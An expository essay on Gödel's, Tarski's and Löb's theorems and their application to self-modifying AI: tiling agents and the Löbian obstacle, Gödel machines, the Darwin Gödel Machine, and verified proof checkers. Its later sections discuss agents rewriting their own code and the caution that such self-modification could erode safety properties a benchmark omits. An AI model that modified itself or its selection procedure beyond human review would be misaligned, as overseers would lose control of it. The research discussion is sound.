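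Philosophers who want a predicate for knowledge, or for informal proof, are reluctant to give up reflection, since nobody can know a falsehood. They usually restrict necessitation instead. In 1960 John Myhill proposed applying the rule only to arithmetical sentences. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) constructs a paradox that arises even under Myhill's restriction, and proposes a different restriction, based on how we derived a sentence instead of on its form. It also proves that a system with this restricted rule, reflection and arithmetic is consistent. Dean, in *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, likewise argues against the unrestricted rule, saying that it conceals an invalid principle about the phrase "there is a proof". Neither proposal helps with Prov(x), because its meaning is fixed and necessitation for it is a theorem.

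### Incompleteness from undefinability

Incompleteness follows from Tarski's theorem, because some formula defines the provable sentences of a sound T and no formula defines the true ones. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) obtains a variant of Gödel's theorem in this way. This argument gives no explicit undecidable sentence, and it assumes that T is sound, whereas Rosser's proof needs only consistency.

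We can weaken the assumption by using the syntactic version of Tarski's theorem. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere 2006, a reprint of his 1969 paper) gives an argument of this kind. Suppose T is consistent and complete and, for every sentence φ, T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) if and only if it proves φ.

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝), so T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.
- If T ⊬ φ, then T ⊬ Prov(⌜φ⌝). Since T is complete, it proves ¬φ and ¬Prov(⌜φ⌝), so again it proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

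If T were complete, it would therefore prove every instance of the T-schema with Prov in the role of True. Prov would then be a truth predicate for T, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

The argument does not mention N, but it assumes that T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) only when it proves φ. A 1-consistent theory meets this condition, while PA + ¬G does not, because it proves that 0 = S0 is provable. Rosser's predicate Prov* removes the extra assumption. If T is consistent, it proves Prov*(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves φ, and ¬Prov*(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves ¬φ. If T is also complete, it proves either φ or ¬φ for every φ, and in both cases it proves Prov*(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ. Tarski's theorem then gives Rosser's theorem, assuming only that T is consistent.

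So the stronger assumption comes from using the semantic version of Tarski's theorem, not from the detour through truth. We can recover the missing sentence from the proof of Tarski's theorem, which shows that the schema fails at the fixed point of the negated predicate. This fixed point is Rosser's sentence R for Prov* and G for Prov.

One further result contains both theorems as special cases. Call a formula Σ₁ if it has the form "some number has property P", where a program can check P, and Π₁ if it has the form "every number has property P". G is Π₁. A Σ₂ formula has two alternating quantifiers, "for some y, for every z", and a Π₂ formula begins "for every y, for some z". In general, Σₙ and Πₙ formulas have n alternating quantifiers. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) gives the following theorem for every n greater than 0:

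If T is a sound extension of PA and a Σₙ formula defines it, then T fails to prove some true Πₙ sentence.

Gödel's proof starts from a sound theory T. If T is Σₙ-definable, then so is provability in T, and "not provable in T" is Πₙ. The fixed-point lemma gives a Πₙ sentence equivalent to the statement that T does not prove it. If T proved this sentence, the sentence would be false, which is impossible because T is sound. So T does not prove the sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

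For n = 1 this is the semantic version of Gödel's theorem. To get Tarski's theorem, suppose that some formula defines truth. It is equivalent to a Σₙ formula for some n, so true arithmetic is a sound extension of PA defined by a Σₙ formula. By the theorem, true arithmetic fails to prove some true sentence. But it has every true sentence as an axiom, which is a contradiction. For every n, Gödel's argument gives a true sentence that the theory doesn't prove, and it becomes Tarski's argument only when we apply it to a theory that proves every true sentence.

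### Salehi's equivalence proofs

In *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, Salehi proves that the semantic forms of the fixed-point lemma, Tarski's theorem, and the incompleteness theorem are equivalent. Here the incompleteness theorem says that every sound theory definable in arithmetic is incomplete. The lemma implies it by the usual argument for G. The incompleteness theorem implies Tarski's theorem because, if truth were definable, true arithmetic would be a sound, definable, and complete theory, which the incompleteness theorem rules out. Tarski's theorem implies the lemma because, as we saw earlier, ¬ψ(x) fails to define truth, and a sentence for which it fails is a fixed point of ψ.

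The equivalence depends on reading Gödel's theorem more broadly than usual. The usual semantic version covers only effectively axiomatized theories, the case n = 1 above. It implies that no Σ₁ formula defines truth, but it doesn't rule out a more complicated formula that does. Salehi's version covers every definable theory, whether or not a program can recognize its axioms, and it implies Tarski's theorem only because of this added generality.

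His later paper, *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, turns to syntactic statements. Salehi starts from a very weak theory that has no multiplication. Its axioms give the order of particular numbers, together with the values of a function ν that takes the code of each sentence to the code of its negation. For any theory T that extends it, he proves that the following are equivalent:

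- Gödel: let U be a consistent extension of T, and suppose that for some formula Ψ(x), U proves Ψ(⌜φ⌝) exactly when it proves φ. Then U is incomplete.
- Tarski: no formula has a T-schema that is consistent with T.
- Carnap: for every formula ψ(x) there is a finite list of sentences such that T proves that at least one of them is equivalent to ψ of its own code.
- Rosser: let U be a consistent extension of T with a formula Θ(x, y) that behaves like a proof predicate. That is, if U proves φ, then U proves Θ(m, ⌜φ⌝) for some number m, and if not, U proves ¬Θ(n, ⌜φ⌝) for every n. Then U is incomplete.

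To derive Tarski's theorem from Gödel's, Salehi supposes that T is consistent with a T-schema. Then there is a structure in which T and the schema are both true. Let U be the set of all sentences true in that structure. U is complete, and it proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the truth formula holds of the sentence's code. This contradicts the Gödel statement.

Deriving the Carnap statement from the Tarski statement shows why the result is a list of sentences instead of a single fixed point. By the Tarski statement, T contradicts the T-schema for ¬ψ. A proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many instances of the schema, say those for A₁, …, Aₖ. So T proves that at least one of these instances is false, and therefore that at least one of A₁, …, Aₖ is a fixed point of ψ, but T may not be able to prove which one.

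A complete theory can always single one out, which is enough for Rosser's argument because it assumes at the start that U is complete. If the Gödel statement failed for some complete U and Ψ(x), then Ψ(y), with an unused extra variable, would be a counterexample to the Rosser statement.

Proving theorems equivalent means little if all of them hold anyway, since any two provable statements are equivalent in a trivial sense. Salehi therefore needs a case in which all four fail. He finds it in the language with addition, < and ν but no multiplication, which we met in connection with the lemma. He begins with an older coding, due to Wilhelm Ackermann, in which a sentence with code c has a negation with code 16(1 + c). He then changes the code of every true sentence from c to 2c, and the code of every other expression from c to 2c + 1. Negation becomes a simple operation on the new codes:

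ν(n) = 16n + 33 if n is even, and ν(n) = 16n + 16 if n is odd.

For example, if a true sentence has the old code c, its new code is 2c. Its negation is false and has the old code 16(1 + c), so its new code is 32(1 + c) + 1, which equals 16 × 2c + 33. We can define ν from addition, so Presburger's method still decides which sentences are true, and a program can compute the new codes.

Let U be the set of all true sentences of this language. U is consistent and complete, and it proves a sentence exactly when the sentence's code is even. The formula "x is even" is therefore both a provability predicate and a truth predicate for U. This refutes the Gödel and Tarski statements for U. The Carnap statement fails for "x is not even", which has no fixed point. The Rosser statement fails if we use "y is even" as the proof predicate and ignore x.

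This coding is consistent with the ordinary theorems of Gödel and Tarski. The last binary digit of each sentence's code records whether the sentence is true, which is possible only because a program can decide truth for this language. If we add multiplication, no program can decide truth, and the ordinary theorems rule out such a coding.

### The same split without the lemma

The contrast between a truth the theory cannot prove and a contradiction also appears in proofs that avoid the fixed-point lemma.

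The proof of Tarski's theorem from Berry's paradox used a formula B(x), meaning "x is the least number that no formula with fewer than 3ℓ symbols defines". B(x) has fewer than 3ℓ symbols, but it defines that number, which is a contradiction. The logician George Boolos used the same idea for provability, and Serény develops it in *Boolos-style proofs of limitative theorems*. Say that a formula φ(x) *names* n in T if

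T ⊢ ∀z(φ(z) ↔ z = n).

We now replace "defines" with "names" throughout, so B(x) means that x is the least number that no formula with fewer than 3ℓ symbols names in T. (ℓ is again the length of the Berry formula, which now contains Prov instead of True.) If T is consistent, each formula names at most one number, so this least number exists. Call it n. Then

∀z(B(z) ↔ z = n)

is true. If T proved it, B(x) would name n, and n would have a name with fewer than 3ℓ symbols after all. So T does not prove this sentence. In the version with truth, the sentence's being true was already enough for a contradiction, because a formula defines a number whenever the corresponding sentence is true. A formula names a number only if T proves the sentence.

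Gregory Chaitin's 1971 proof of incompleteness works the same way. Suppose all programs are numbered, and let C(n) be the smallest number of a program that outputs n. Suppose also that program number c searches the theorems of T for one of the form C(z) > c and outputs z if it finds one. If the search succeeds, program c outputs z, so C(z) is at most c. The computation can be checked in T, so T also proves that C(z) is at most c and is therefore inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves no sentence of the form C(z) > c. But only c + 1 programs have numbers from 0 to c, so for at least one of the c + 2 values of z from 0 to c + 1, the sentence C(z) > c is true but not provable in T.

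Salehi adapts this argument to Tarski's theorem by assuming that True(x) exists and letting programs check whether it accepts a given sentence. Program c searches for the least z such that True accepts the sentence C(z) > c. The search must succeed, because one of those c + 2 sentences is true and True accepts every true sentence. The program then outputs z, so C(z) is at most c, which contradicts the sentence that True accepted. When the program searches for proofs instead, it can run forever without finding one, which leaves a true sentence unproved but causes no contradiction.

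Neither argument for Tarski's theorem fully avoids diagonal reasoning. We have already seen this for B(x), and Chaitin's program must use its own number c. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, and its proof uses a diagonal step much like the one in the fixed-point lemma.

### One theorem or two

Lawvere's 1969 paper makes the strongest case that Gödel's and Tarski's theorems are instances of a single result. Lawvere stated that result in category theory, but Yanofsky restated it using only sets and functions.

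Let A and Y be sets, and let f be a function that gives a value f(a, b) in Y for any a and b in A. If we fix b, we get a function of a alone, so we can think of f as a list of functions from A to Y, one for each b. Let α be any function from Y to Y, and define

g(a) = α(f(a, a)).

If g is on the list, there is some c such that g(a) = f(a, c) for every a. Setting a = c gives f(c, c) = α(f(c, c)), so f(c, c) is a fixed point of α. So either α has a fixed point or g is not on the list.

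In Cantor's theorem, α has no fixed point. Let f(a, b) be 1 if a is in the b-th set of numbers and 0 if not, and let α swap 0 and 1. The function g therefore describes a set missing from the list. For the fixed-point lemma, let A be the set of formulas with one free variable, and let f(φ, χ) be the sentence χ(⌜φ⌝). If α takes σ to ψ(⌜σ⌝), then g is on the list (up to provable equivalence), because arithmetic can represent the diagonal function. So α has a fixed point, the sentence θ.

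Yanofsky's presentation of this second case is flawed because he treats provably equivalent formulas as the same object, and under that convention α is not a function. The sentences 0 = 0 and S0 = S0 are provably equivalent, but if ψ(x) is x = 2430, then ψ holds of the first sentence's code and not of the second's. We can repair the argument by keeping the formulas distinct and requiring only that the two sides of the final equation be provably equivalent, but the result is the usual proof in different notation. Lawvere avoids the problem because his α is negation, and the negations of equivalent sentences are equivalent.

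Yanofsky's general scheme explains the diagonal step that the two proofs share, but it does not by itself distinguish provability from truth. In his treatment of Tarski's theorem, he takes a formula for being a "(true) theorem" and concludes that a theory with the fixed-point lemma cannot express its own theoremhood. But PA does express its own theoremhood, with Prov(x). It only lacks a formula that it can prove of every theorem and refute for every other sentence. Yanofsky's conclusion from all his examples, that trouble arises whenever a system can describe its own properties, is therefore too simple for Gödel's and Tarski's theorems.

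Lawvere makes the distinction in an appendix to the reprint. He considers a formula that takes the code of φ(x) and a number a, and is supposed to match φ(a). Let B be a set of sentences, and require a match only when both sides belong to B. If B contains only the sentences that T proves or refutes, provability meets the requirement. If B contains all sentences, no formula can meet it, because such a formula would define truth. In a complete theory these two choices of B are the same, so no complete theory of this kind is consistent.

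Raymond Smullyan argued that Tarski's theorem deserves much of the attention that Gödel's receives. It is easier to prove, since the proof does not require expressing proof-checking in arithmetic, and the semantic version of incompleteness follows from it in a few lines. *Smullyan's truth and provability* (2024) supports this view by using a single abstract framework of Smullyan's to derive the fixed-point lemma, Tarski's theorem and a version of Gödel's theorem, which says that every sound theory definable in arithmetic is incomplete. Salehi proved this version equivalent to Tarski's theorem. According to *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020), Albert Visser derived even the second incompleteness theorem from Tarski's in 2019, without self-reference. The same work still calls Tarski's theorem a consequence of Gödel's, because Tarski's proof applies the fixed-point lemma.

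Others value Gödel's theorem because it needs no notion of truth. Trinity College Dublin's *Rosser's theorem* notes that soundness refers to an interpretation of the language, whereas consistency and completeness require only negation. Rosser's version therefore makes almost no use of the interpretation.

The disagreement is largely about which version of Gödel's theorem to compare. The semantic version for definable theories is Tarski's theorem in another form. Rosser's version follows from the syntactic form of Tarski's theorem, but only after we have constructed Prov*, which requires most of the work in Gödel's paper.

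The theorems also differ in whether arithmetic can express them directly. "If T is consistent, then T proves neither R nor ¬R" is a claim about which numbers code proofs, so PA can express it, and PA can also prove it. The semantic version of Tarski's theorem cannot be translated directly because it refers to the set of true sentences, which no formula of arithmetic defines. PA can only treat candidate formulas τ(x) one at a time, proving λ ↔ ¬τ(⌜λ⌝) for the corresponding λ.

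## Machines that rely on their own proofs: from Löb's theorem of 1955 to 2026

Suppose a machine may run a program only after proving in T that the program will never shut the machine down. One such program checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and shuts the machine down if it finds the code of a proof in T of the Gödel sentence G. If T is consistent, no number codes such a proof, so the program is harmless. But the machine can never run it, because T would first have to prove that G is unprovable, and T would then prove G.

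The machine therefore needs a deadline for its search and a default for programs it hasn't settled by then. If it rejects them all, it rejects some harmless ones, and if it accepts them all, it accepts some that do harm after the deadline. Adding G to T lets the machine approve this particular program, but not the corresponding program that looks for a proof of G₁ in the enlarged theory.

It is harder for a machine to approve a program that itself acts on proofs. The approving machine must rely on proofs it has not examined, and Löb's theorem limits how far it can do so.

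### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what happens if we apply the fixed-point lemma to Prov(x) instead of ¬Prov(x). This gives a sentence H such that T ⊢ H ↔ Prov(⌜H⌝). If T proves H, then H is true, and if T doesn't prove it, H is false. Neither possibility leads to an obvious contradiction. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T does prove H. His theorem covers every sentence φ, provided that T contains PA, as we assume from here on:

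If T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

For H, the premise is half of the equivalence that the lemma supplies, so H is provable. Montague's theorem already implies that a consistent T fails to prove some instances of reflection, such as the one for G. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance for a sentence exactly when it proves the sentence itself.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which logicians call the derivability conditions. To save corner quotes, we write □φ for Prov(⌜φ⌝).

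- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Gödel's proof of the first theorem already used D1. D2 holds because a proof of φ → χ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line χ, is a proof of χ, and T can prove this. D3 is D1 carried out inside T, and it takes the most work to prove. It is consistent with the earlier observation that T may fail to prove φ → □φ, because D3 covers only the case where φ is itself a claim that something is provable.

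Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. By the fixed-point lemma, there is a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. D1 applied to one half of this gives T ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
3. Using D2 twice, we get T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
4. By D3, T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ.
5. Lines 3 and 4 give T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
6. By the assumption, T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
7. Lines 1 and 6 give T ⊢ ψ.
8. By D1, T ⊢ □ψ.
9. Lines 6 and 8 give T ⊢ φ.

The sentence ψ amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Replacing provability with truth gives Curry's paradox, for example "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then what it claims holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This is what the sentence claims, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. A theory with the whole T-schema could prove any φ this way. With Prov in place of True, the argument needs the extra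 assumption in line 6, so it proves only those φ for which T already has reflection.

### The second incompleteness theorem

The sentence Con(T), which is ¬□(0 = S0), expresses that T is consistent. Suppose T proves it. Then T proves □(0 = S0) → 0 = S0, because it refutes the "if" part. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = S0. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

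Gödel stated this result in his 1931 paper and argued for it by formalizing the proof of the first theorem. Using the derivability conditions D2 and D3, we can prove within T that T proves G only if T is inconsistent. This gives □G → □(0 = S0), and hence Con(T) → ¬□G, so T proves Con(T) → G. T also proves the converse, because everything follows from a contradiction. G and Con(T) are therefore equivalent in T, and adding G as an axiom amounts to adding the axiom that T is consistent.

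T does prove its own "consistency" when we express it with Rosser's predicate Prov*, but Prov* satisfies D1, so it must violate D2 or D3. A machine that certified itself with Prov* would rely on a notion of proof that it could not reason with in the ordinary way.

### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied Löb's theorem to machines that build other machines. They call a design "tiling" if a machine with that design will approve a successor that shares it, as one tile continues the pattern of the last.

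Suppose a machine performs an action b only if T proves Good(b), a sentence meaning that b has an acceptable result. Building a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′ is also an action, so the parent must first prove that everything the successor does will be good. It can't do this by working out the successor's actions in advance, because a successor is usually built to be faster or better informed, and it may face situations the parent hasn't foreseen. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about the successor's general rule, which they call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

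From the successor's code, the parent can prove that if the successor does b, then T′ proves Good(b). To conclude that b is good, it also needs

Prov′(⌜Good(b)⌝) → Good(b).

This is reflection for T′. If T′ is T, then by Löb's theorem the parent can prove reflection only for actions that it has already proved good. A stronger T′ doesn't help, because every theorem of T is also a theorem of T′, so if T proved reflection for T′, it would also prove reflection for T.

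The difficulty extends to actions that are obviously bad. Let b be the action of blowing up the laboratory, and suppose T proves ¬Good(b). The parent wants to show that its successor won't prove Good(b) in T and then blow up the laboratory, so it would have to prove that T has no proof of Good(b). This would amount to proving Con(T), because T would be inconsistent if it proved both Good(b) and ¬Good(b).

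The parent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with every instance of reflection for Tₙ. All these theories are sound. A machine that uses Tₙ₊₁ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ, but a machine that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor of this kind. If we want a hundred generations, we can start from T₁₀₀, but we have to choose the number at the beginning, and each generation can prove less than its parent.

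Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong if a machine simply trusts its own future proofs. The machine's goal is that someone presses a button, today or later. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed eventually. Because it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed and that it can safely do nothing today. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Each version's reasoning looks acceptable if we assume that the next version's proofs are correct. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory T cannot in general prove that its own proofs are correct.

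### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for theories that would allow an unlimited number of generations. One approach uses an infinite sequence of sound theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Proving consistency is enough if Good(b) is Π₁, as with "no disaster ever happens" in a world that a program can simulate, because a consistent theory of this kind proves only true Π₁ sentences.

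Such a sequence need not run out, as T₃, T₂, T₁, T₀ does, if the number of remaining generations depends on something that never happens. Let Uₙ be PA plus the axiom that if x is the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC set theory, then we can add consistency axioms to PA x − n times in a row without causing a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such x and the axiom is true for every n. Uₙ can prove that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases. If ZFC is consistent, then so is Uₙ₊₁, because ZFC proves its axioms. If ZFC is inconsistent, the axiom of Uₙ allows one more consistency axiom than the axiom of Uₙ₊₁ does, which is enough to show that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

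Each machine still has a weaker theory than its parent, and the axiom is unrelated to the machine's goals. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls the known constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

A different repair, which Benja Fallenstein devised, allows parent and successor to use exactly the same theory. Its name is parametric polymorphism. In a simplified version, we add to the language of PA a constant κ that stands for some unspecified number. For every formula φ(x), the theory T_κ has the axiom

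κ > 0 → (Prov_κ(⌜φ(κ)⌝) → φ(κ − 1)).

So whatever T_κ proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The theorems of T_κ are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If κ is 1, they require the theorems to be true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. The case of 2 follows from the case of 1, and so on.

The machine now acts only if it can prove that its action leads to no disaster within the next κ steps. Its successor starts one step later and follows the same rule. By the axiom, the parent can trust the successor's proof for κ − 1 steps. Adding the parent's own step gives the κ steps it had to prove safe.

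This method works for any number of generations, but the theory never proves κ > 0, since it would then prove its own consistency. As far as the machine can prove, κ might be 0, in which case its rule would guarantee nothing. We can conclude from outside the theory that the rule prevents disaster forever, but the machine cannot, even though the theorems hold for every value of κ. The method also needs a goal that we can break into separate steps, such as "no disaster happens" but not "someone eventually presses the button."

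Other proposals change what the successor may do or what the machine believes about itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency* considers letting the second machine help prove theorems but forbidding it to act. The first machine can then check each proof itself. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Such limits avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but they remove the freedom that made a successor attractive.

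*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead describes agents whose knowledge is always true but who do not always know whether they know something. For such agents, at least one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem fails, so the theorem cannot be derived for their notion of knowledge. This may describe people better, but Prov(x) satisfies D1 to D3, so a machine whose rule is to act on proofs in T would still face the obstacle.

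Limiting the length of proofs makes partial self-trust possible. For any fixed k and any φ, T proves that if φ has a proof with fewer than k symbols, then φ holds. T can check every string that short, so it proves either φ itself or that φ has no such proof, and the implication follows in both cases. Grigoryan (2026), in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, lists this method among several responses, along with probabilistic reasoning, and judges that none fully removes the obstacle. The method does not cover longer proofs, and checking every string quickly becomes infeasible as k grows.

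### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a machine that can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of its initial program deals with the outside world by any ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs.

The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial program, the rewards it receives, its environment (possibly in terms of probabilities) and its utility function, the quantity it should maximize. It produces pairs consisting of a candidate program, *switchprog*, and a proof. It stops when it has proved a sentence of the following kind, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

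utility of running *switchprog* at time t > utility of continuing to search.

The machine then runs *switchprog*, which may replace the old program entirely, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality accounts for every rewrite that the old searcher might find later. Proving a target theorem therefore means proving that waiting for a later rewrite is no better than making this one now. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the short time needed to install the change.

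His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which isn't quite enough. The proof relies on the claim that the searcher could not prove *switchprog* was the best choice if it were not, but a consistent theory can prove false sentences, as PA + ¬G does. The machine's axioms must at least be sound about target theorems. They include assumptions about hardware and environment, and a wrong assumption about the environment can yield a false target theorem without any contradiction.

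Schmidhuber accepts that Gödel's theorem limits the Gödel machine, which must ignore any improvement that its axioms cannot prove useful. He isn't worried because, he writes, people cannot do much either where no proof exists. His claim holds for a sentence that no acceptable theory can prove. But people can adopt new axioms or test a change without first proving that doing so is useful, while the machine needs such a proof from its current axioms before it may do either.

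Löb's theorem raises a further problem. Schmidhuber says that a proof of a target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all later rewrites it affects. This is easy to justify for some changes, such as a faster searcher that finds the same proofs in the same order, because the machine can compare the two searchers without deciding whether the proofs lead to true conclusions. If the new searcher would make different rewrites, the machine cannot predict them. The obvious argument that they are improvements is that the new searcher will have proved them useful, but that argument needs reflection. By the optimality theorem, the machine's rewrites are good if its axioms are correct, but the theorem doesn't give the machine a way to prove this for itself.

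### The Darwin Gödel Machine

No one had a practical way to build a Gödel machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, even an extra tool for running tests, which seems sure to help a coding program, can confuse it in a setting the tool wasn't designed for. Their system, the DGM, tests changes by experiment instead of requiring a proof that they help.

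It starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model and a small amount of Python code that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model stays fixed, and the agent may rewrite only the Python code. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few children, but giving every agent some chance.
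2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child doesn't have to be better than its parent to enter the archive. In the lineage of the best agent for SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, scores fell twice before rising again. A Gödel machine could take such a step only if it first proved that the lower score would lead to better results later.

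After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has problems in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some of the gain on the 50 problems was therefore specific to them, as expected when a system picks the best of many candidates by their scores on a small sample.

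Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents could not use their abilities to make further improvements, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and one bad change made later progress harder. Each did worse than the full system on both benchmarks.

The improvements carried over to other models. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot made only a small gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%.

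These results show that a program can make useful changes to itself without proving anything about them. They do not give the assurance that Schmidhuber or Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, since a test on 200 tasks can miss a fault in the agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the agents worse in that respect over many generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and found no harmful behavior.

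The DGM also does not let agents rewrite the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive, so that procedure is never used to approve its own replacement. Some other systems relax this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as systems that can modify their own procedure for making modifications. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's aim of judging a rewrite by everything that follows from it, but it still relies on estimates rather than proofs.

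### How people verify proof checkers

Proof assistants face a milder form of the successor problem. Mathematicians rely on them to accept only correct proofs, but a bug in the kernel, the small central part of the program, could let through a proof of 0 = S0. So it makes sense to verify the kernel, and the natural tool for this is a proof assistant.

We need to prove both that the program follows the rules and that the rules never lead to a contradiction. The program follows the rules if it accepts a proof only when the logic permits every step. Gödel's second theorem does not prevent a system from proving this about its own kernel, because the proof only compares a program with a specification. Proving that the rules never lead to a contradiction requires stronger assumptions.

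John Harrison dealt with both in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006). HOL Light is a proof assistant whose kernel has only a few hundred lines of code. Since it cannot prove its own logic consistent, Harrison gave two proofs that come close. In one, HOL Light proves its logic consistent without the axiom of infinity, which guarantees an infinite collection of objects. In the other, it proves its full logic consistent with the help of an additional axiom that provides a much larger universe of sets. A parent approving a successor has the same two options, since it can weaken the successor's theory or strengthen its own.

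In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a version of HOL Light verified down to the machine code. They used a different proof assistant, HOL4, to show that any theorem Candle produces is true according to the intended meaning of the logic. HOL4 has essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so the proof again rests on an assumption about sets that goes beyond that logic.

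Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) is a checker for Lean 4 written in Lean itself. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the standard C++ checker. Carneiro also began to prove in Lean that the checker follows the rules of Lean's logic. A completed proof would rule out many programming errors, but Lean would still need an extra assumption to prove that its logic is consistent.

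Fallenstein and Kumar connected this work with self-modifying machines in 2015. They implemented a form of reflection in HOL4 that let a user go from "HOL proves φ" to φ by assuming that a certain very large set exists. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets, they could implement a relative of parametric polymorphism for systems that replace themselves. Someone willing to assume enough set theory at the start can therefore solve the successor problem in practice. The extra assumptions seem reasonable to many mathematicians, but a machine that did not already have them could not justify them by its own proofs.

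### Systems that do not act on proofs

An obvious objection is that Löb's theorem limits a kind of machine that no one is building, because current AI systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems. Language models can write proofs, but they can also act without one, and nobody requires them to prove that a successor is safe before they help build it. The DGM shows how much a system can achieve with tests alone.

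Another objection applies even to machines that do use proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a proof about the outside world depends on arbitrary assumptions about how likely various observations are and how reliable the machine's own memory is, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. The objection holds for any claim that a robot will not break a cup. It is less convincing for claims about programs, such as the claim that a new kernel accepts the same proofs as the old one, because the assumptions about hardware are few and easy to test.

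The best reply to the first objection is that small risks add up over many rewrites. If a system rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, we should expect about a thousand such errors. Tests on a few hundred tasks cannot show that the risk is low enough, while a proof could cover every case if its assumptions were correct. This is a reason to want proofs for systems that change themselves many times without supervision, but a much weaker one if people review each new version or if some fixed part of the system controls all the changes.

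The reply also doesn't show that Löb's theorem itself will matter to systems that weigh probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to turn this into a positive result. They ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to modify itself. In their sense, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second.

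Under updateless decision theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. Trust is easy to prove in this version. If rewards depend only on the agent's behavior and not on how the agent produces it, then any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that leads to the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because this agent settles everything in a single calculation, it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict, which is the kind of trust the Vingean principle requires.

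The other version chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, although pressing green both times would earn more. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself so that it always presses green.

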